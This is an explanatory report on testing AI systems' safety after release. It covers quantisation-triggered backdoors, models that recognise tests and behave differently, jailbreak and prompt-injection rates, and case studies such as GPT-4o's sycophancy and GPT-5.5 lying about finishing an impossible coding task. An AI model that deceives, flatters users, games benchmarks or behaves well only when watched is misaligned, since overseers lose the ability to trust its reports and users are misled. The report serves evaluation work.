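Providers compress models to run them more cheaply, mainly through quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning, which removes some of the weights. Moderate quantisation has preserved safety results better than fine-tuning has. In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) applied five compression techniques to three models and tested eight properties, including toxicity, privacy, fairness and resistance to attack. Models quantised to 4 bits per weight largely kept the original models' results. Quantising to 3 bits or pruning half of the weights made the results significantly worse.

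That study concerned models that nobody had tampered with. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira, Vero and colleagues showed that an attacker can publish a model that behaves well until someone compresses it. Quantisation compresses a model by rounding its weights, so 0.26 and 0.34, for example, both become 0.3 when rounded to one decimal place. The attacker first trains a harmful model and works out how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value. The attacker then trains the harmful behaviour out of the full-size model while keeping each weight within those limits. A user who tests the full-size model sees nothing wrong, but quantising it restores the harmful behaviour.

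An assessor can give more weight to a safety result from the full-size model if the original developer compressed the model moderately. If the compressed copy came from an unknown publisher, a test of the full-size model provides little evidence about the copy.

### Which safety scores follow general capability

If a safety property depended only on general capability, an assessor could carry a result over between any two equally capable models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined each model's scores on standard capability benchmarks into a single number, then measured how closely safety benchmark scores correlated with it across models. Some correlated closely, including TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, at about 0.8, but others, such as tests of social bias, did not. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored as more dangerous.

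The researchers mainly worried that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. Their results also mean that an assessor can't tell from the label "safety benchmark" whether a score will carry over to a related model. A test of truthfulness, for example, may mostly measure knowledge, which increases with capability.

Later studies have separated these properties more clearly. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used neutral questions to establish what models believed, then pressured them to say something else. Larger models held more accurate beliefs but were no more honest about them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to manipulate 22 AI agents into breaking their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and an agent's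 resistance had little relation to its model's size, capability or the amount of computation it used.

OpenAI's last two general models before the summer of 2026 show a similar split. The figures come from the GPT-5.5 system card, which includes results from UK AISI, Irregular (a security company) and Apollo Research (which tests models for deception).

| Property | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
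| Expert cyber tasks solved within five attempts (UK AISI) | 71.4% | 90.5% |
| Long cyberattack scenarios solved (Irregular) | 5 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| Simulated network attacks completed (OpenAI) | 73% | 93% |
| Avoided prohibited content on harassment (OpenAI) | 79.0% | 82.2% |
| Avoided prohibited content on extremism (OpenAI) | 100% | 92.5% |
| Lied about finishing an impossible coding task (Apollo) | 7% | 29% |

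All three cyber capabilities improved, although UK AISI's margins of error overlap. Some results on prohibited content improved and others worsened, and OpenAI judged the two models about equal overall. Lying on the impossible coding task became about four times as common, but GPT-5.5 did not act deceptively on Apollo's other tests of covert behaviour. An assessor who carried over GPT-5.4's results would have been roughly right about prohibited content but would have greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.5 lied on the coding task.

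For dangerous capabilities, a result from a stronger related model can serve as an estimated upper limit on what the untested model can do. If a large model cannot carry out an attack, a smaller version of it probably can't either. Honesty, refusals, bias and resistance to manipulation have no comparable limit, so the untested model needs its own test for these.

A larger model's result may not be an upper limit on what a smaller related model can do. In GPT-5's simulated network attacks, OpenAI found that the smaller reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, did noticeably better than the full-size one. Without hints, the larger model solved none of the five scenarios, while the smaller one solved one, in two of its 30 attempts. With hints, the smaller model became the first to solve a scenario based on an online shop. OpenAI thought the larger model probably did worse because it typically stopped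 working sooner.

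## Testing a system after its release

If neither a predicted score nor a related model's result is reliable enough for the decision, someone has to test the released system itself. Testing a property after release, called retrospective measurement, lets the assessor use tests that did not exist at launch and study how people use the system. But by then the developer may have changed the system, and newer prompts and tools may bring out abilities that nobody could have used on release day.

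METR, a non-profit, regularly tests leading public models in this way. It estimates each model's 50% time horizon on software tasks, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing, though the model may work much faster.

### The procedure

1. **Define the property and the pass mark.** Write down what counts as a failure, and how many failures are acceptable, before seeing any results. An assessor who sets the mark afterwards can pass or fail almost any system.
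2. **Identify the version.** Record the dated model name, the provider, the settings and the safeguards.
3. **Secure access.** For an openly downloadable model, find a provider that runs it correctly. For a closed one, ask the developer for the exact version and for permission to test it.
4. **Choose the tests and comparison models.** Include at least one model with a known result on the same test, to reveal any difference in the set-up.
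5. **Set the elicitation.** Choose prompts, tools and computing effort using practice tasks that won't count towards the result.
6. **Decide the number of trials.** Work it out from the pass mark.
7. **Run the test and read the transcripts.** Look for broken tasks, cheating and runs that stopped too early.
8. **Report the result with its date and conditions.** Include refusals and discarded runs.

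METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes most of these steps. METR first uses a small practice set of tasks to choose a scaffold, which is the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps, and to fix spurious failures. It then runs each task in a larger, separate test set six times. If it tuned the scaffold on the test tasks, the scores would partly reflect the tuning. Language models and keyword searches flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and several people review the flagged runs. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but repairs and restarts usually stretch the whole process to at least one or two weeks.

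METR cannot test every notable release. On its page, it names Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon, and warns readers not to treat the list as complete. A model's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence about the model.

### What the system was like at release, and what it is like now

An auditor investigating an incident from last spring needs different tests from a buyer, because the auditor needs to know what the system was like then and the buyer needs to know what it is like today.

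| Choice | The system at release | The system now |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The dated release version | The version users reach today |
| Prompts and tools | Those available at release | The best available today |
| Safeguards | Those active at release | Those active today |
| Comparison models | Its contemporaries | Current alternatives |

Suppose the release version scores 40% with the tools available at release and 52% with today's tools, and the current version scores 60% with today's tools. Newer tools then account for 12 points of the increase and the developer's changes for eight. An assessor who tested only the current version with today's tools and reported 60% as the release-day result would overstate that result by 20 points.

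The middle figure matters most for dangerous capabilities in openly downloadable models. Anyone who kept a copy can combine it with tools invented later, so a release-day score of 40% may understate what the model will eventually help someone do.

### METR's re-measurements

METR's results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 show how much an estimate can change when only the method differs. In December 2025, METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 289 minutes. The following month, METR (2026) introduced a new task suite, with 228 tasks instead of 170, and replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, an open-source framework from UK AISI. The new estimate was 320 minutes.

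METR also ran the old tasks in the new software, which gave an estimate of 270 minutes. This suggests that the change of software lowered the estimate by about 19 minutes and the change of tasks raised it by about 50, though random variation between runs affects both figures. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty, since the confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes on the old suite and from 170 to 729 on the new one.

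Other models' estimates moved further:

| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The older models' estimates fell and the newer ones' rose, so the estimated doubling time of the horizon since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. An assessor who compared GPT-5's new figure with another model's old one would mistake part of the change in estimates for a difference between the models.

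In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, which METR (2026) explains in detail. For each model, METR fits the curve

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is again an S-shaped curve. METR's software had penalised large values of β, which made the curves too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task, so the penalty had inflated their horizons. Removing it cut recent models' estimates by up to 20%. A full 20% cut would take Claude Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to 256, below METR's first estimate.

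The curve can also give a model a lower estimate when its record improves. When METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The original curve had to be shallow to allow for a few failures on easy tasks. Without those failures it could be steeper, which lowered the estimate.

The choice of tasks matters more than any of this. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours, and quotes David Rein of METR, who stressed that the measurement is extremely noisy. A main contributor to the original study had already warned, in a January note from METR (2026), that many people overstate the precision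 of the estimates.

METR (2026) also called the expanded suite nearly saturated in its February progress report, and in May it marked estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next major update, published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. An assessor comparing an older model with the latest ones would need the older model's results on the new tasks too.

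In 2022, Stanford's academic leaderboard HELM tested language models after their release on a large scale. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, covers 30 models from 12 organisations on 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions and summarising text. Before HELM, the average model had results on 17.9% of these scenarios, and some prominent models had none in common. HELM raised the average to 96.0%.

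HELM gave every model the same kind of prompt, which made the scores comparable but did not necessarily show each model at its best. Meta's OPT scored 79.1% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, when HELM presented each possible answer separately. It scored 30.2%, close to guessing, when HELM listed the answers together as in an exam. A test used to compare models therefore needs a check that its format suits each of them.

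### Changed and retired models

A developer can change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of code answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

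Neither result shows that GPT-4 had become less capable. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which prevented the code from running unedited. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also pointed out that the first draft of the study had tested the model only on prime numbers. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so the model's default answer had changed, but there was no clear evidence of a change in its mathematical ability.

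An assessor can guard against changes to the system during a test by using a dated version, if the developer offers one, and by running the same prompts at the start and end. If the two sets of answers differ more than answers from repeated runs on the same day, the system has probably changed. This check matters most for consumer apps, because the developer can also change the filters and standing instructions around the model.

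Once a developer withdraws a model, outsiders may be unable to test it. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. It had tested o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4 on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew both models.

Anthropic committed in November 2025 to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promises customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, which is long enough for a test like METR's if the assessor is ready to start. Keeping the weights makes later tests possible, but outsiders still need Anthropic's permission to run them. The weights don't include the filters, instructions and tools that were in place at release, so those need separate records.

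### Contaminated tests

A model may score well on a test because the questions or answers were in its training data. This is a risk whenever the test was public before training ended. Testers can avoid this by using questions written after the model's release, since the release version cannot have been trained on them. But a model with web access can still look up the answers during the test.

If only an old test is available, an assessor can compare the system's scores on the public questions with its scores on private or newly written ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote new problems in the style of a popular public test. Some models did clearly worse on the new problems, but the leading models showed little sign of a drop.

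METR made a similar check by removing the 15% of its tasks that are public. Most models' 50% horizons moved by no more than 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the change came from five public tasks in AI research. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR noted that the model does particularly well on this type of task generally. METR suspects that the drop shows how much a handful of tasks can move an estimate. A gap between scores on public and private questions is therefore a reason to investigate but does not prove contamination.

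### Elicitation and safeguards

On the same set of older tasks, o3's time horizon was 94 minutes under Vivaria and 78 under Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes under Vivaria and 164 under Inspect. When METR compared the scores task by task, only o3 and GPT-4o showed a statistically significant difference, and both did better under Vivaria. An assessor who tested those two models only under Inspect would have slightly underestimated them.

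A test's result can depend on how much computing the system is allowed to use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures cyber ability with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads or writes) per task. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that even with that limit, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in the institute's narrow cyber suite. The institute said that without the limit, success rates would be too high to estimate a time horizon reliably.

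Signs of weak elicitation include tool errors and many runs that end at the token limit. An assessor can also check for it by doubling the limit on a sample of tasks. If the score rises, the original result was a lower bound on what the model can do.

Safeguards cause a similar problem, because outsiders usually can't switch them off. Suppose a model answers 80 of 200 questions about a dangerous skill correctly, gets 80 wrong and refuses 40. Its score is 40% if refusals count as failures, 50% if they are excluded and 60% if they count as successes. The 40% figure describes what a user gets by asking directly. An assessor can say only that the score for the underlying capability is between 40% and 60%, assuming the model was trying on the questions it answered.

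To narrow that range, the assessor needs a version without safeguards. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) cites tests of such versions by METR and SecureBio. Such a test shows what the model could do if someone defeated its safeguards, so the assessor still has to test the ordinary version to learn how well the safeguards work.

### Models that recognise a test

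A test of propensity is misleading if the model behaves differently when it recognises the test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests and temporarily lowered emissions. The argument applies even if the model has no conscious intentions, since the cars had none either.

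In one hypothetical example, a coding assistant passes 1,000 tests and is then used for 10,000 tasks. Before the tests, there is a 50% chance that it is misaligned. A misaligned assistant would have a 1% chance of inserting a security flaw in each task, independently of the others, so its chance of passing every test would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Passing all the tests would therefore make misalignment very unlikely.

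The calculation fails if the assistant can tell tests from ordinary use. A misaligned assistant that recognised every test and behaved well in it would always pass, so the clean record would leave the estimate at 50%. If it recognised 99% of the tests and behaved well in those, only ten of the 1,000 would provide any evidence, and the estimate would fall only to 47%.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, found that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Models have probably improved at this since. Testers can look for remarks in a model's reasoning that it may be in a test, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down. A better check is to run the same test in an artificial form and a realistic one. If the model misbehaves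 more often in the realistic form, the artificial results are too optimistic. After release, testers can use real conversations to build the realistic form.

### How many trials

Suppose a system completes 300 independent trials without a failure. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set the chance of a clean record at 5% and solve for the failure rate p:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 1%

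This is the 95% upper limit. After n clean trials, the limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. The table applies the rule to a system with a million uses a day.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit | Failures a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
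| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, since the 300 clean trials are consistent with anything from no failures to 10,000 a day.

The rule assumes that trials are independent, but repeated runs of the same prompt often aren't. METR found that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. If an assessor runs 30 prompts ten times each, and each prompt gives the same outcome every time, the effective sample size is 30 rather than 300, and the upper limit is 10% instead of 1%. The limit also applies only to uses that resemble the prompts in the test.

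A test that allows no failures can reject acceptable systems. Suppose the pass mark is a failure rate below 1% and the system's true rate is 0.5%. The chance of 300 trials without a failure is 0.995³⁰⁰, or 22%, so the system would fail the test 78% of the time. With 2,000 trials, the assessor could allow up to 12 failures and still put the upper limit on the failure rate below 1%. The same system would then pass 79% of the time.

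### From test samples to rare failures

Few assessors can run three million trials for each property, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures from smaller samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how likely each query is to produce the behaviour, instead of recording only whether it did so once. A few queries are much riskier than the rest and cause most of the failures when millions of people use a system.

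In their method, the risk of the worst queries follows a regular pattern as the number of queries grows. Write a query's risk as 10^−k. In the extreme tail, k shrinks by roughly the same proportion for every tenfold increase in the number of queries. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour (k = 6), and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (k = 4). Here k has shrunk by a third, so the forecast continues in the same way:

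| Number of queries | k for the riskiest | Its chance of producing the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

A test with 1,000 queries, each run once, would almost certainly have found nothing. Jones and colleagues fit the pattern to several of the riskiest queries because a forecast from two points would be fragile. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, on behaviours including help with dangerous chemicals.

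An outsider may struggle to apply the method. Measuring a one-in-a-million chance requires either millions of repeats or the probabilities that the model assigns to each word, which developers of closed models often withhold. The forecast also assumes that future queries come from the same mix as the test queries, but people trying to defeat the safeguards will choose much riskier ones.

In importance sampling, the tester oversamples inputs that are likely to cause a failure, then reduces their weight to match ordinary use. If one use in 10,000 is a risky type of request and the system fails on 2% of those requests, they cause about two failures per million uses. The tester can measure that 2% with hundreds of trials instead of millions, but has to know which requests are risky and how common they are. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024)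 found that importance sampling beat simple random sampling on small models.

### Stored transcripts

Records of past behaviour may be the only evidence of what a system was like at release, particularly if the developer has since changed or withdrawn it. They also show how the system behaved in real use, rather than in a test it might have recognised. Public collections include WildChat, with a million conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share in return for free access, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, with a million conversations across 25 models.

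Transcripts from old tests can also reveal a property that the testers did not score. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, used language models to search the logs of more than 20,000 agent runs. They found behavior that the accuracy scores had not shown. Some agents looked for the benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task, and others misused credit cards while booking flights.

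Automated searches need human checks, especially when the behaviour being searched for is rare. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 100 of 100,000 conversations, and a classifier catches 90% of the real cases but wrongly flags 1% of the others. The classifier will flag 90 real cases and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of the flagged conversations contain the behaviour. Counting the flagged conversations without reading them would overstate the behaviour's frequency about elevenfold.

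Transcripts are also a selective record. Volunteers may avoid sharing sensitive conversations, and developers delete records after a time. An assessor cannot use transcripts alone to test what would have happened with a different prompt. Charnock and colleagues report that METR and Redwood Research could not query the model involved when they investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. The investigators also had so much material that they had to delegate substantial analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

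### Faster tests and evaluators inside the laboratories

The two researchers who noticed the missing results for GPT-5.4 Pro proposed that an existing organisation keep a team of one to three people ready to assess important models soon after release. They saw cost as the main obstacle. Testing early would help with several of the problems above, because the release version would still be available and the team would use the elicitation methods of the time. But the team would still be unable to switch off the model's safeguards and would know little about its training data.

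Embedded assessments address these problems by giving independent evaluators access similar to what employees have, usually in the developer's offices. With enough access, they could run a withdrawn version, switch off its safeguards, search the training data for test questions and read internal logs. Charnock and colleagues describe two early cases. In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI working on the Hugging Face investigation.

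In a longer assessment, METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Readers therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

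Newer agreements limit such removals. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic cannot block METR's reports and can request removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo's terms, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Zvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they provide less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

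The evaluators' independence also matters. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic chose Accenture and is paying for the work, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months. These would begin with how developers monitor, restrict and align the AI they use internally. OpenAI's first agreements also focus on models in training and internal use. A buyer will still need an outside test to find out whether a released product flatters its users or treats some groups worse than others.

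## What later tests found in systems released without them

Later tests have found serious faults in some of these systems and little wrong in others. In several cases, comparable systems released with published safety results did no better.

### GPT-4o's sycophancy

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

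OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of check that the company ran before launching such updates:

- Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.
- Expert staff spent time talking to the model, in what the company called "vibe checks".
- Safety tests covered mainly the harm a malicious user could do, along with answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
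- A small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings and usage with those for the old one.

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made them part of its launch process. The automated test results looked good and the trial users liked the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

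The user trial could not have shown whether the model was sycophantic, because people may rate a model more highly when it flatters them. OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Researchers led by Mrinank Sharma at Anthropic had already published a sycophancy test that measures how far a model's accuracy falls when the prompt suggests a wrong answer to a factual question. OpenAI could have run it, but the test might have missed this fault, because a model can stick to the right answer in chemistry and still encourage an angry user to do something rash.

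By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when metrics looked good, and to publish known limitations with each update.

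OpenAI later published sycophancy scores for GPT-4o in the GPT-5 system card of August 2025. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its successor, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early measurements on real ChatGPT traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with gpt-5-main among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 using a sycophancy score as a reward, so the model may have improved more on this kind of test than in general.

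These figures show that the version in use that summer was still measurably more sycophantic than its successor. They do not cover the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn within days, so they do not show how much worse that version had been.

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025, and Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model it examined except OpenAI's o3. The sycophantic models included Anthropic's own Claude models, which had been released with long system cards.

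### GPT-4.1

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that this was because GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" (AllSides, 2025). This is a reasonable argument about dangerous capabilities but not about propensities, such as how readily a model goes along with misuse.

Outside testers had results within weeks of GPT-4.1's release. Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, reported that after training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers substantially more often than GPT-4o. AiNews reports that in about 1,000 simulated cases run by SplxAI, a company that sells red-teaming, GPT-4.1 strayed off topic and allowed intentional misuse more often than GPT-4o.

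SplxAI thought the cause might be that GPT-4.1 follows explicit instructions more closely. A customer can easily write down what a model should do, but the list of things it should not do is much longer. If SplxAI is right, a company that moved its product from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and kept the same instructions could have lost some protection without knowing it.

In Anthropic's tests that summer, GPT-4.1 was much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to cooperate with simulated misuse, but so were GPT-4o and o4-mini, which both had system cards. OpenAI also highlighted the strong results of its reasoning models, such as o3. The type of model therefore seems to have mattered more than whether it had a system card, although o4-mini was a reasoning model and did badly.

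OpenAI responded to the early findings with guides to writing instructions for GPT-4.1. In May 2025 it also launched a web page of safety results for its models, including GPT-4.1.

### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, drew attention to the missing card eight days later. The first safety figures came in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

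The table shows the main results for the version that customers use through the programming interface (API).

| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful requests | xAI's own set | 0% |
| Answers to harmful requests made to it as an agent | AgentHarm | 14% |
| Hijacking by hidden instructions | AgentDojo | 2% |
| Lying under pressure | MASK | 43% |
| Political bias, from 0 (none) to 1 | xAI's own set | 0.36 |
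| Sycophancy, as relative loss of accuracy | Sharma and colleagues' test | 7% |

The card does not establish that these results, most of them reassuring, describe the system people were using in July. xAI tested the versions available in August, which had standing instructions to refuse clearly harmful requests, resist jailbreaks and be honest. The company reported that these instructions sharply reduced deception and political bias, but gave no figures for the system without them. If xAI added the instructions after the launch, Grok 4 was probably more deceptive and more politically biased in July.

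Grok 4's 43% lying rate was within the ordinary range for leading models. When MASK's creators tested such models earlier in 2025, many lied in roughly 20% to 60% of cases. Grok 4's rate was also below xAI's own limit of 50%. A critical commentary, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, points out that xAI's next model, Grok Code Fast 1, scored 71.9%. xAI published that figure in a model card and released the model anyway, arguing that people would use it for coding rather than as a general assistant.

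The results for biology are more worrying. With safeguards removed, Grok 4 correctly answered 60% of the text-only questions in the Virology Capabilities Test through the API and 71% in the web version. Human experts score 22.1%. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, Grok 4 scored 47% and 44% respectively, compared with 38.4% for experts. xAI had filters against biological and chemical weapons requests by August, but the model card does not give the date they were added. For six weeks, people outside the company had no published evidence about the model's biology capabilities or the filters.

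Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 to its cloud customers, ran its own tests. It warns in its catalogue entry that Grok 4 is less aligned than the other models it had evaluated and offered in the same way, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. This is hard to reconcile with a 0% answer rate on harmful requests, but both findings may be correct because the two companies used different tests and perhaps different standing instructions. A buyer who plans to write their own instructions should give more weight to Microsoft's warning.

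xAI has since published cards for later models. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) from September, it stated that it had evaluated the model's safety before release, and in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) from November it reported pre-release testing largely similar to that for Grok 4.

### Government tests of Chinese models

The US government's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI therefore tests these models whether or not anyone suspects a problem with a particular one, but the government has an obvious interest in the outcome. When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates".

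#### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek's technical report on R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, covered mathematics, coding and general knowledge but included no benchmark results on resistance to misuse. Eight months later, CAISI compared R1, its May update R1-0528 and DeepSeek's V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, but under a common jailbreak it complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task.

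How bad this looks depends heavily on which models are used for comparison. Within two weeks of R1's release, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested it with 50 harmful requests. Their attacks succeeded every time against R1, but also 96% of the time against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 86% of the time against GPT-4o, both of which had model cards. The rate for OpenAI's o1-preview was much lower, at 26%. R1 was therefore only slightly worse than some well-documented models of the time, while its update was far worse than the American models of mid-2025.

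DeepSeek published safety results in September 2025, when *Nature* printed a revised version of the R1 paper. The company rated the model's built-in safety as moderate and comparable to that of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. This rating is consistent with Cisco's result, and also with CAISI's, because CAISI did not include GPT-4o in its comparison. DeepSeek also reported that its external risk controls made the service considerably safer, but people who download the model and run it themselves don't get those controls.

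#### GLM-5.2

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 with no results on cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared about three weeks later and covers all three.

The results on agent security are the most reassuring. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with the best of 31 public attacks for each type of scenario, and none of them hijacked the model. When an automated system developed new attacks specifically for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other downloadable models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. That comparison is weaker evidence because it covered only one malicious task.

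GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, with or without a public jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit development tasks that did not sound openly malicious. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

Some of the difference from the American models may come from filters rather than the models themselves. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters on, as the public uses them, but ran a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 on its own servers. It warned that results from Z.ai's own service might differ. The comparison is useful to a company that plans to run GLM-5.2 itself, but anyone who downloads the model can also remove its safeguards, so even a version that scores well on refusals offers little protection against someone determined to misuse it.

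#### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

Tests done after release can still leave the most important property unmeasured. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI measured its capabilities and political censorship but published nothing on its resistance to misuse. The cyber results were mildly reassuring, since the model solved 50.5% of the tasks in one benchmark, compared with 65.6% for GPT-5 and 66.7% for Claude Opus 4. It agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English, so a buyer who tested it only in English would have underestimated the censorship.

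CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 bears on whether developers' published scores are a fair sample. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were both about two months old at the time. On CAISI's own benchmarks, V4 performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them because V4 did badly on them.

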